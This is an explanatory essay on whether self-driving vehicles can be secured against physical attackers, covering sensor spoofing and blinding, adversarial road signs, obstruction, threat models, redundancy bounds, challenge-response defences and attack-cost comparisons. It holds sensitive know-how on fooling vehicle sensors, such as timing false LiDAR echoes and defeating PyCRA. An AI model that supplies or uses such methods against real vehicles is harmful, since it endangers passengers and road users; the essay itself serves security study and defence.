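# Can Self-Driving Vehicles Be Secured Against Determined Physical Attackers?

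## How a self-driving vehicle perceives the road and how it can be attacked physically

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle in which software steers, accelerates and brakes using data from sensors that detect the vehicle's surroundings. The most familiar kind is the robotaxi, a driverless taxi. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* reports that Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had by Waymo's own count driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, according to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026).

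A physical attacker targets a self-driving car, its sensors or the scene around it, without breaking into its computers. For example, someone at the roadside who wants a car to crash, or at least stop, as it approaches a junction could shine a light or send a radio signal at its sensors, put a sticker on a sign, or step off the kerb. People disagree about whether any car can be fully secure against an attacker with enough money, skill and time, and whether such an attacker could do some damage even to a car with excellent sensors. The answers determine which attackers it makes sense to design cars to withstand.

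### From sensors to brakes

Engineers usually divide driving into stages. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, adds localisation, which means working out where the car is.

At the junction, the sensors take new measurements many times a second. Perception software turns them into a list of objects (a red light, a van waiting on the left, a cyclist) and tracks each one from frame to frame. Localisation places the car on a map, often to within centimetres. Prediction estimates where the van and the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. Planning then picks a path and a speed, such as stopping at the line until the cyclist has passed, and control sends the matching commands to the brakes and steering. The sensors, perception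 software and localisation make up the perception stack, and prediction, planning and control all depend on its output.

An attacker exploits that dependence. Kapse gives the example of a misread traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But errors can also disappear before they reach the later stages. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, a false object has to appear in several frames before the software starts tracking it, and even more consistently before it affects prediction. A false object that does persist may do more harm in the later stages than in the earlier ones. For example, the prediction software can extend a distant phantom van's path until it crosses the car's own, which makes the planner brake hard. An attack succeeds at the system level when it changes what the whole vehicle does. Much of the published research shows only that an attack can fool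 one component, which is a much weaker result.

This chain is also a simplification. In some "end-to-end" systems, a single neural network turns sensor data into steering and braking commands. Waymo has moved partway towards this design. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a shift from many specialised modules to a few large models, with a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer should catch a bad plan, but it is less clear that it would catch a plan that is sensible for a scene the vehicle has misperceived. That depends on whether the layer has its own source of information about the road. Zhang and colleagues left end-to-end driving out of their survey, so their findings may not all apply to the newest designs.

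### What each sensor measures

For security, it helps to know whether a sensor emits a signal or only receives one. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) defines a passive sensor as one that relies on signals already present in its surroundings. An active sensor emits energy and measures what comes back.

A camera passively records incoming light as a flat image, and a neural network marks out the objects in it, giving each a box, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Cameras capture the colour of a traffic light and the words on a sign. They do not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from the image. They also perform badly in glare and darkness.

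LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is an active sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. If an echo takes time *t*, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so the echo from a van 30 metres away arrives after about 200 billionths of a second. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional "point cloud" of the scene. Waymo (2026) notes in presenting its sixth-generation system that LiDAR works on unlit roads because it supplies its own light. Rain, snow, fog and dust scatter the pulses and shorten the sensor's range. An attacker can also exploit the timing, since a false pulse that arrives ten billionths of a second early or late shifts the object's apparent distance by a metre and a half.

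Radar is also an active sensor, but it uses radio waves. The frequency of the outgoing wave rises during each sweep, and the receiver mixes the echo with the wave being sent at that moment. The difference in frequency gives the distance, and the change in the echo from one sweep to the next gives the speed. Radar works well in fog and rain, though it produces a coarser image than LiDAR or a camera.

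A car's GPS unit receives signals but doesn't transmit any. Each GPS satellite, about 20,200 kilometres up, broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver uses each signal's travel time to calculate its distance from that satellite. NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?* explains that a receiver needs at least four satellites to find its position. Three would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect. NIST says GPS is accurate to within 4.9 metres, which is more than the width of a traffic lane. A robotaxi therefore cannot steer by GPS alone, and Waymo says its cars find their exact position by matching live sensor data against detailed maps made in advance.

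Sensor fusion combines the reports of several sensors into one estimate. In their survey *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) distinguish two methods. Early fusion merges the raw data before any software looks for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds its own objects, and a further step matches them. This step projects the LiDAR's box for the van onto the camera image, then divides the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. If the result exceeds a set threshold, the boxes are treated as one van. Either way, someone has to decide whether the car should treat a pedestrian as real when the camera software finds one and the LiDAR software finds nothing.

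Companies disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars, with overlapping views (Waymo, 2024). Tesla's Cybercab has eight exterior cameras and no LiDAR. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, attributes Tesla's choice to the argument that human drivers manage with eyes and a brain, and to cost: in 2019 the sensors and computers on a Waymo might have cost more than $100,000, against perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's cameras and computer. Both companies had weather, darkness and ordinary traffic in mind, but an attacker can deliberately target the sensor that is easiest to fool.

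### Four families of physical attack

Blinding or jamming overwhelms a sensor so that it returns no useful data. An attacker at a junction might aim a strong light at the car's camera so that glare hides the traffic light. Low sun can do the same by accident, which is one reason engineers have long considered this failure. A blinded sensor is fairly easy to notice because a washed-out image looks like a fault.

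Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. In the standard example, an attacker fires laser pulses into a LiDAR, timed to resemble echoes from a car that is not there. *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2018) calls this attacker an "illusionist", a category that also covers anyone who delays, relays or replays a genuine signal. Attackers can also spoof satellite positioning by forging satellite signals. Spoofing is harder to notice than blinding because the sensor appears to be working normally.

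An adversarial object is an object, sticker or sign designed to make recognition software err. For example, a stop sign with a computed pattern on it may still look like a stop sign to human drivers while the car's software labels it as something else. The error occurs in the software that interprets the image, not in the camera.

The line between adversarial objects and spoofing is not always clear. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes attackers who show a picture of a pedestrian on an electronic display, and classifies this as spoofing. By the definitions used here, the display is closer to an adversarial object, because the camera records it accurately. The distinction affects which defenses work. Checking whether a signal is genuine would not stop this attack, but a LiDAR might well measure a flat panel where the camera software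 detects a person.

An attacker can also use ordinary force or obstruction, such as putting a cone on the bonnet, throwing a brick through the windscreen, or standing in the road and refusing to move. The scene is real, the sensors and software read it correctly, and the car stops because it should. Monteuuis and colleagues count this as an attack on perception and give the example of a pedestrian who fakes a collision to block the car or extort money. It fits their scheme slightly awkwardly, since nobody has deceived the car, except perhaps about the pedestrian's intentions.

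### What counts as damage

The worst outcome is injury or death, to passengers or to anyone nearby. Even braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can hurt a passenger without a seat belt or cause the driver behind to run into the car.

A stopped vehicle is a much smaller harm than a crash, and much easier to bring about. An attack that aims only to stop or delay the car is a denial of service. It is awkward to defend against because stopping is also the car's own safety measure. When an automated vehicle cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Waymo's cars, for instance, carry a second computer that brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. A car that responds cautiously to a suspicious signal may therefore avoid a crash but give the attacker the stop they wanted. How much that matters depends on where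 the car stops, since a stop that is only a nuisance at the kerb is dangerous on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway.

Property loss covers smashed sensors, burnt or dented cars, stolen cargo and the fares a company loses while a car is off the road. It may be what thieves and vandals care about most, and improving the car's perception does little to prevent it.

The last kind is many vehicles failing at once. Knutsson mentions in *Waymo's cheaper robotaxi tech could help expand rides fast* that a power outage in San Francisco left Waymo's robotaxis stalled. The outage was not an attack, but it shows that cars of one design can share a failure in a way that human drivers seldom do. An attacker with a laser can reach only the cars in front of them, but a doctored sign stays in place, and if it deceives one car, it has a fair chance of deceiving every passing car that runs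 the same software.

Much of the disagreement about security arises because people don't say what kind of damage they mean. The claim that a determined attacker can always do some damage is almost obvious if a ten-minute delay counts, but far stronger if it means that the attacker can kill a passenger on demand without anyone seeing how.

### Who the attacker is

A threat model defines the attackers a system has to withstand by their goals, knowledge and means. It should also cover their access, meaning how close they can get and for how long.

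Some attackers' goals make them predictable. Monteuuis and colleagues distinguish a "malicious" attacker, who wants to do harm and gains nothing by it, from a "rational" one, who wants profit and chooses targets accordingly. Attackers also differ in their knowledge of the car's software. A white-box attacker knows all of it, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only watch what the car does. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found that black-box attacks were mostly on cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar tended to assume inside knowledge. An attacker's means are money, equipment, expertise and time. Access matters too. An attacker with a minute on the pavement can carry out some attacks, and one with a night alone with the car in a depot can carry out others, such as tilting a sensor slightly so that it measures everything in the wrong place.

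Pranksters want a laugh or a video, or perhaps resent the cars. They know what anyone can learn by watching one drive past, and they use whatever objects are at hand. There are also likely to be many of them, which may cause an operator more trouble than a skilled attacker would.

A criminal group wants money from the passengers, the cargo or the company. It can hire an expert and perhaps buy a car with similar sensors to practise on. But if a laser costs more than the robbery will bring in, the group will block the road with a van instead.

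A state might want to kill a particular passenger and make the death look like a software fault, or to stop a city's robotaxis during a crisis. It can pay for months of testing, recruit an insider at the manufacturer, and discard methods that fail. Its main worry is probably that someone will trace the attack to it.

A state is the clearest example of a well-resourced attacker, meaning one that is not limited mainly by money, expertise, equipment or time. Such an attacker still has to keep a beam on a small sensor as the car moves, has to be near the road or leave something there, and runs some risk of getting caught. It can also use simple methods, such as throwing a brick.

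Four positions on how far such attackers can be resisted run through the debate, and they are not all rivals:

1. No perception system can be fully secure, because a car must act on signals that other people are able to change.
2. Even if the sensors were perfect, an attacker could still do damage by simpler means, such as a brick, a cone or a person in the road.
3. A car with several independent kinds of sensor makes deception impractical, because the attacker has to fool all of them at once, in agreement with each other, while the car is moving.
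4. Some attacks will succeed whatever the sensors, so engineers should concentrate on limiting the damage that a successful attack can do.

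## The argument that no perception system can be fully secure

The simplest argument against perfect security starts from the fact that a self-driving car perceives the road only through its sensors. In *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) call sensors "proxies of reality" and describe a chain of blind trust inside them, in which each electronic component processes its input as if it were valid.

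Suppose the road ahead is clear, and an attacker wants the car to brake for a van that isn't there.

1. The car's software chooses an action from the signals that reach its sensors, plus whatever it has stored, such as a map. It has nothing else to go on.
2. Some situations call for different actions. On a clear road the car should drive on, and with a stopped van ahead it should brake.
3. On the clear road, the attacker makes every sensor receive exactly the signals it would receive if the van were there.
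4. The same software with the same inputs produces the same output. If it makes random choices, it produces the same outputs with the same probabilities.
5. The car therefore behaves the same way in both situations, and in at least one of them it behaves wrongly.

Making the software choose randomly doesn't help. If it brakes 70 percent of the time on these inputs, it is wrong 70 percent of the time when the road is clear and 30 percent of the time when the van is real. The two error rates add up to 100 percent whatever the braking probability. Better software doesn't help either, because the argument covers every possible algorithm.

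### How much the attacker has to control

The argument depends on step 3, which assumes a very capable attacker. To fool one of Waymo's sixth-generation cars, with its 23 cameras, LiDARs and radars, the attacker would have to supply the van's image from several angles, its laser echoes and its radio echoes, and keep all of them changing correctly as the car approached. Published attacks on LiDAR alone fall well short of that. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers can inject only a limited number of false points over a narrow angle, and that faking an object within five metres of a modern sensor remains difficult.

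Hiding a real van is harder still, because the attacker has to remove genuine signals as well as add false ones. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) calls this signal masking. The attacker has to overpower, modify or cancel out the true signal.

In other respects, though, the premise is stronger than an attacker needs. The false signals don't have to match a real van's exactly. They only have to be close enough that the software makes the same decision, and software discards most of what the sensors record. Some decisions also depend on very few sensors. Only a camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so an attacker who controls what the cameras record at a junction controls nearly all of the car's evidence about the light. (The movement of the cross traffic gives some indirect evidence.)

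An attacker can also satisfy the premise by changing the scene, without forging any signal. A full-size dummy van, like those engineers use to test emergency brakes, reflects real light, laser pulses and radio waves. Yan and colleagues leave such attacks out of their model because better sensor design would not stop them. Their example is warming a thermometer with a hairdryer. The thermometer correctly measures the air next to it, but its reading is misleading about the room. It is debatable whether a car that stops for a dummy van has made a mistake, since there is a large object in the road, but an attacker who wanted the car to stop has succeeded either way.

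A human driver would brake for the dummy van too. The argument applies to any driver that relies on perception, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer human drivers to software.

### Counting corrupted sensors

A version of the argument with a weaker premise is more useful in practice because it covers attackers who control only some of the sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi worked it out in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) for control systems like those that run power grids and chemical plants.

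In their model, the state of the system is a list of numbers *x*, such as positions and speeds, that changes over time according to a known linear rule. Each of *p* sensors measures some combination of those numbers, so the full set of readings is *y* = *Cx* + *e*, where the matrix *C* describes what each sensor measures and *e* is the error that the attacker adds. The attacker can add errors of any size to the readings of up to *q* sensors, but cannot switch to different sensors later. The task is to recover *x* from the readings.

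Fawzi and colleagues proved that recovering the true state is impossible exactly when two different states could both explain the readings, each with no more than *q* corrupted sensors. This is the indistinguishability argument with a limit on how many channels the attacker can forge. Recovery can therefore be guaranteed only if fewer than half of the *p* sensors are corrupted, however many measurements the system collects over time. Almost all systems of this type can correct any number of corrupted sensors below half, so a system with five sensors can usually cope with two corrupted ones.

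The static case shows where the half comes from. Suppose nothing moves, every uncorrupted sensor measures the same distance without error, and the attacker can corrupt up to *f* sensors. If there are 2*f* sensors, half may report 30 metres and the other half 60. Each group contains *f* sensors, so either could be the corrupted one, and no rule can determine which. With 2*f* + 1 sensors, at least *f* + 1 are uncorrupted and report the true distance, while at most *f* can report a false one, so the majority value is correct. Correcting for *f* corrupted sensors therefore takes at least 2*f* + 1 sensors in total.

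Detecting that something is wrong takes fewer sensors than finding out what is wrong, because the car needs only one uncorrupted sensor whose readings conflict with those of the corrupted ones. If an attacker can corrupt up to *f* sensors, a car with *f* + 1 always has at least one uncorrupted sensor. With *f* or fewer, the attacker can corrupt them all and make their readings agree.

An attacker might want a self-driving vehicle with three independent, equally informative sensors to perceive a van 30 metres ahead as 60 metres away.

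- If the attacker corrupts one sensor, the readings are 30, 30 and 60. The majority gives the right distance.
- If the attacker corrupts two, the readings are 30, 60 and 60. The car can detect that something is wrong, but a majority vote now picks the false distance, and the car brakes too late. If the attacker is clumsy and the readings come out as 30, 45 and 60, there is no majority at all.
- If the attacker corrupts all three, the readings are 60, 60 and 60, and there is nothing to detect.

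With two corrupted sensors, the safe response is to distrust the vote and slow down. But a car that stops whenever its sensors disagree will also stop for an attacker who can corrupt only one of them. Two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement. Shoukry and colleagues give the example of a car whose GPS and wheel sensors disagree about how fast its position is changing. One of them must be faulty or under attack, but the mismatch doesn't show which.

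Cameras, LiDAR and radar are not three equal votes, partly because their measurements are noisy. Even without an attack, a camera's estimate of the distance to a van may differ from the LiDAR's by a metre or more. The software therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can hide a small error within that tolerance.

A car's sensors also measure different things. In Fawzi and colleagues' model, a system can correct *q* corrupted sensors only if every possible false change to the state would alter more than 2*q* of the readings. The limit therefore depends on the feature that the fewest sensors can measure. Turning a red light green changes nothing in the LiDAR or radar data. If only one camera faces the light, the car can't correct or even detect corruption of that camera's reading of the light's color, however many LiDAR units it has.

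More cameras might not help much, because one doctored sign affects every camera pointed at it, even if the cameras are counted as independent sensors. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) argue more generally in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that redundant sensors protect against random faults but are ineffective against an attacker who knows a particular type of sensor and targets it.

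The number of sensors an attacker must corrupt also depends on the fusion software, which doesn't weigh all its inputs equally. Zhang and colleagues treat an attack on a fused system as successful only if the false reading dominates the combined estimate. An attacker may need to corrupt only one sensor if the software relies on it heavily, but corrupting two may achieve little if the software gives them little weight.

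However, the model assumes a stronger attacker than a car would face on the road, because it allows errors of any size and any starting state. Real attackers have limited power, and real vans don't jump 30 metres between frames. Fawzi and colleagues mention that a designer could build in such prior knowledge, but they don't pursue it. A car that rules out impossible motion might withstand attacks that would succeed in their worst case. Their bound is best read as a warning that voting works only while the uncorrupted sensors outnumber the corrupted ones, which nobody can confirm just by counting the hardware.

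### Testing for forgery with an active sensor

Step 3 is weaker for active sensors such as LiDAR and radar. The echoes these sensors receive depend on what they sent out, so an attacker has to produce false echoes that match the transmission. If the sensor varies its transmissions at random, the attacker can't prepare those echoes in advance.

Shoukry and colleagues first published a defence based on this idea in 2015. They call it PyCRA, for physical challenge-response authentication. In ordinary computer security, a challenge is a question that only the right party can answer, such as a request for a password. In PyCRA, the challenge is a short silence. The sensor multiplies its normal signal by a random sequence of ones and zeros, so it transmits nothing at unpredictable moments. Real objects only reflect the sensor's signal, so if the returning signal doesn't die away during a silence,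 someone else is transmitting.

A careful attacker will watch for the silence and stop transmitting too. But no physical device can stop instantly, and the attacker can't stop early because the timing is random. In one example from the paper, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to fade, while the sensor's own signal took 35 and could easily have hidden it. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict how its signal should fade. It subtracts the prediction from the measurement, averages the square of what remains over a short window, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. Shoukry and colleagues also propose a "confusion phase" of weak, noisy transmission, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell when a silence has begun.

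The same principle, applied to LiDAR, would limit how close to the car a fake object could appear. If attackers can't predict a pulse, they have to wait for it to arrive before responding, and their signal travels back no faster than light. Equipment 30 metres from the car could then fake an object 30 metres away or farther. To reliably fake a nearer one, even a well-funded attacker would have to move the equipment closer.

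Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on simpler devices, namely magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed and readers for radio identification tags. They expected it to work on radar and optical sensors too, but did not test it on those. They also assumed that the object being measured is trustworthy, so PyCRA does not cover the dummy van, which stops reflecting when the transmitter stops, just as a real van would.

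Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) published an attack on PyCRA in *Sampling Race*, about a year after PyCRA was first published. They put PyCRA on a medical device that counts the drops in an infusion, and bypassed it completely with cheap electronics. The attack exploits timing. PyCRA's only secret is the moment when the transmitter changes level, and anyone nearby can observe the change once it happens. Because a digital sensor samples the returning signal at intervals, an attacker who reacts quickly enough can adjust the false signal before the sensor can detect the spoofing. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust, general defence against spoofing of active sensors existed at the time.

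Shoukry and colleagues were right that an attacker's delay can never be zero, but a sensor can detect the attacker this way only if it can measure a delay that short. Faster sampling would help, but *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) reports the criticism that PyCRA would need very high sampling rates and a good deal of computing to work in practice. The outcome therefore depends on which side has the faster electronics, and a well-resourced attacker might beat a sensor built for a mass-market car.

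A camera emits nothing, so nothing in the light that reaches it depends on a secret that only the car holds. Shoukry and colleagues describe passive sensors as naive listening devices that relay whatever they receive. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen make the stronger claim that the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". A passive receiver can check a message if the sender has signed it, as some navigation satellites now do, but the light reflected from a van carries no signature. The car could flicker its headlights in a secret pattern and check the image for that pattern, but the camera would then be part of an active sensor, and the check would work only within the range of the headlights.

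The car's own movement gives a weaker check. As a camera moves, near objects shift across the image faster than distant ones, and a picture on a flat screen doesn't reproduce that. This makes forgery harder but not impossible, because the attacker can watch the car move and adjust the picture.

### Whether errors in image recognition are inevitable

The indistinguishability argument is about missing information. Adversarial objects are a different problem, because the camera records a doctored stop sign well enough for a correct answer and the software still gets it wrong. Better software could in principle fix this, but the record is discouraging. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) recount how other researchers broke an entire group of defences that had appeared at a single machine-learning conference that year. They then ask whether some errors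 of this kind are unavoidable for any classifier, meaning any software that assigns labels to images.

They treat an image made of *n* colour values, each between 0 and 1, as a point in an *n*-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. An image has an adversarial example if the classifier gives a wrong label to a point within some small distance ε of it.

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional space that is easiest to picture on a sphere. On a globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip reaching a tenth of a radius south of the equator covers about 55 percent of the surface. On a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, the same combined region covers more than 99.5 percent, so almost every point in the southern half is close to the northern half. Similarly, if a label takes up half the space or less, nearly every point in its region is close to a point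 with a different label, whatever the region's shape.

For the cube, the result is a formula. Pick a random image from a class that the classifier assigns to less than half of the cube. With probability at least

1 − *U* · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image already or mislabels some other image within distance ε of it. The exponent follows Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, who corrected a misprint in the original theorem. *U* is the peak density of the class, which is high when its images crowd into a small part of the cube. If the images were pure random noise, *U* would be 1, and more than 99 percent of them would be within distance 1 of an error. A distance of 1 is what it takes to change a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum.

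Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to match, so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, *U* is enormous, and the formula may guarantee nothing. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this and list other ways around their theorems. An attack may exist but take too much computation to find. A classifier could also answer "don't know" for most of the cube, though an attacker could then push ordinary images into the "don't know" region. In a car, that might well cause an unnecessary stop. Shafahi and colleagues end by calling their question "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how one measures the size of a change.

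*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) argues that robust classification of natural images must be possible to some degree, because people are very good, though not perfect, at recognising images that have been slightly changed. The paper proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the images of at least one class are concentrated in a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier does exist, but the proof doesn't provide a general method for building one.

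Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real photographs are concentrated. They made copies of the same images at several resolutions, so that only the number of pixels changed. The images were concentrated, and increasingly so at higher resolutions. But when the team put their measurements into the formula above, it gave a probability below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these images.

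They then attacked 192 trained networks, and the attacks got easier as resolution rose. For a classifier built on CLIP, a widely used image model, the average squared change needed to fool it on 90 percent of the images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images, raised the change needed, but it still fell more than fivefold over the same range. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't claim to know whether geometry or the design of the networks is responsible. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier argued that resolution alone makes no fundamental difference. They proved that simply enlarging an image does not change the limit, and found that small colour photographs were far easier to attack than enlarged images of handwritten digits with about the same number of values per image. They attributed the difference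 to the complexity of the images, which suggests that street scenes may also be easy to attack because they are complex.

None of this transfers directly to the roadside. At the highest resolution, the changes that fooled the CLIP classifier were typically about a tenth of one brightness step on the usual 256-step scale. An attacker who can edit the image file can make changes that small, but one standing at a junction can't control a camera's image that finely. Physical attackers typically make a large change to a small area instead. Shafahi and colleagues have a theorem for attackers who alter a limited number of pixels, but it lets them choose pixels anywhere in the image, whereas a sticker changes only the patch it covers. So nobody has proved that adversarial objects must always work against cars. The main reason to expect them to keep working is the history of broken defences.

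### Guarantees inside a stated bound

Some researchers have responded to that history by looking for provable defences. A certified classifier gives a label with a guarantee that no change to the image below a certain size would alter it. Pal and colleagues call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if an attacker who can change every image by up to ε can cause errors on at most a fraction δ of them. Calling a classifier "robust" means little without giving both numbers.

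Randomised smoothing is a common way to get such a guarantee. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the original barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p* above one half, no change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, this limit is about 1.16.

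That guarantee holds against every attacker, including a state with a laboratory, but it covers only small changes to the image. Turning a black patch of 10 × 10 pixels white moves the image by a distance of about 17, which is more than the proof covers. The classifier may still label the altered image correctly, but this is no longer guaranteed.

A bound based on area suits stickers better than one based on distance. Suppose the software cuts the image of a sign into 40 vertical strips, classifies each strip separately and counts the votes. A sticker of limited width might touch at most five strips. If "stop" gets 30 votes and the runner-up gets eight, the attacker can at worst change the count to 25 against 13, and "stop" still wins. This guarantee holds whatever the sticker's pattern or position. It doesn't cover a wider sticker, several stickers spread across the sign, or a bin bag over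 the whole sign. The method also reduces accuracy, because a narrow strip is harder to recognise than the whole sign.

Pal and colleagues show that a bound needn't be a simple distance. They built a classifier whose guaranteed region has flat faces and a shape that depends on the training data. On handwritten digits, this classifier and randomised smoothing each certified some changes that the other could not. Combining the two covered more changes than either did alone, but still not all of them.

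Tsai and colleagues judge that certified defences are less practical for driving software, which has to react in real time, because they often require a lot of computation and are "limited to specific attack models". A guarantee about the label on one image also doesn't cover the distance to the sign, the LiDAR data or what the planner does next. Whoever picks the bound is in effect picking a threat model, and the proof's usefulness depends on how well that model matches real attacks.

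### The cost of an attack

The impossibility argument rules out perfect security, but it doesn't measure how difficult or expensive an attack would be. It treats an attacker who needs a sticker the same as one who needs to rebuild the street. Fawzi and colleagues' bound depends on the number of corrupted sensors, regardless of how hard each one is to corrupt, which could vary enormously. Shin and colleagues needed only cheap electronics to defeat a defence based on the laws of physics, but nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to make 23 sensors on a moving car detect the same fake van at once.

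Designers of safes have long faced the same kind of limit. A burglar with enough time and the right tools can open any safe, so testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand an attack.

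## The argument that attackers will always have simpler ways to cause damage

Someone who wants a self-driving car to crash may have easier options than fooling its software. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made this objection to much of the research on adversarial objects. One of its five authors, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written some of the early work on adversarial examples.

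### The stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues looked at well over fifty papers proposing defences for image-recognition software. Nearly all assumed an attacker who starts with an ordinary image and changes it only slightly. The usual justification was that an attacker could make self-driving cars crash by subtly altering a stop sign.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone with this goal would choose this method. The attacker has no need to be subtle, and could cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and defeats the recognition software every time, in any light and from any angle. Subtle changes are hard to make that reliable, and may not work on the software in a real car. Even the conspicuous stickers that researchers put on stop signs in 2017 took more work than putting a bag over a sign, and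 their effect on real cars is disputed.

Gilmer and colleagues apply the same test to other supposed targets, asking whether an attacker would prefer to attack the machine learning or do something else. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines could craft a number plate that software misreads, but a clear spray that spoils the photograph would also stop a person from reading it. Someone trying to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera. They looked for a real product that an attacker could exploit only by making an undetectable change, and didn't find a convincing example.

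Later work supports the claim that the published attacks are demanding. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) reviewed what 14 attacks on driving software required. Common requirements were access to the software's internal parameters, the chance to query it repeatedly, or direct control over the images reaching it. A real attacker would seldom have any of these. An attacker can develop a pattern on substitute software and hope it works on the real system, but Marchiori and colleagues note that cruder changes to the image often work better.

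Gilmer and colleagues also say that a useful threat model should give neither side a practical method that always works. The attacker needs real restrictions but must still be able to do some damage within them. A model in which the attacker controls every signal reaching a car fails this condition, because no defence could succeed. Such a model is useful for proving that perfect security is impossible, but not for choosing between two designs.

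The stop sign example is awkward because knocking down a sign always defeats software that looks for stop signs, so a threat model that allows it can't be used to compare two versions of that software. The threat model is useful only if the test measures what the whole car does. A car with no sign to read might still stop because its map shows a stop line, or because it detects a lorry coming from the left.

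### The argument in terms of cost

The objection is easier to test as a claim about how much effort each attack takes. Suppose an attacker can cause a particular harm in several ways. A rational attacker chooses the easiest, so protection against that harm depends only on how much effort the easiest method takes. Making any other method harder has no effect, and making the easiest one harder helps only until it takes as much effort as the next easiest.

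The figures below are invented. They describe an attacker who wants to cause one crash at one junction, and they assume all three methods would work. The total cost is the preparation cost plus the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost to the attacker of getting caught.

| Method | Preparation | Chance of getting caught | Total if getting caught costs $100,000 | Total if getting caught costs $10 million |
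|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted sign | $10,000 | 2% | $12,000 | $210,000 |
| Removed sign | $100 | 5% | $5,100 | $500,100 |
| Object dropped on the road | $100 | 10% | $10,100 | $1,000,100 |

For the attacker who would lose $100,000 if caught, removing the sign is the cheapest method, at $5,100. If the carmaker improves its software until a crafted sign would cost a million dollars, this attacker still pays $5,100. If the city instead fixes its signs so firmly that removing one costs $50,000, the attacker switches to dropping an object, at $10,100. Making removal almost ten times as expensive therefore only doubles the cost of causing a crash.

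The order of the defences matters as well. Suppose the city then puts up barriers that raise the cost of dropping an object to $30,000. The crafted sign is now the cheapest method, at $12,000, and better software is worth paying for until it raises that cost to $30,000 too. The argument therefore shows that defending the software is a poor use of money only while an easier attack remains open.

### When the methods are not interchangeable

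The calculation depends on the three methods causing the same harm, and often they don't. A large object on the road might only make the car stop, and a missing sign might not affect a car that has stored the locations of signs. In the comments on Schneier's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), a post on a security blog, a Tesla driver says the dashboard changed to the right speed limit at the right place even though the sign was covered in ice. Another commenter asks which source the car should use when a city changes its signs overnight. A car that always relied on its map would ignore new signs as well as doctored ones.

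Some attackers want a specific error. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which require one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, for which any wrong answer is enough. A bag over a sign hides it but won't make the car read a higher speed limit, though a picture of another sign might. Marchiori and colleagues expect targeted errors to remain difficult to cause, but they expect denial of service to get easier as software takes over more of the driving. Almost anything will stop a car, so the simpler-means argument is strongest for attackers who only want to do that.

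The risk of getting caught can reverse the ranking. The last column of the table describes an attacker for whom exposure would be a disaster, such as a state that wants a death to look like an accident. For this attacker, the crafted sign is the cheapest of the three attacks, at less than half the cost of removing the sign. With these figures, the ranking reverses when getting caught costs more than $330,000. Gilmer and colleagues accept the general point, writing that a less noticeable change could give an attacker better deniability or let the attack last longer before anyone discovers it.

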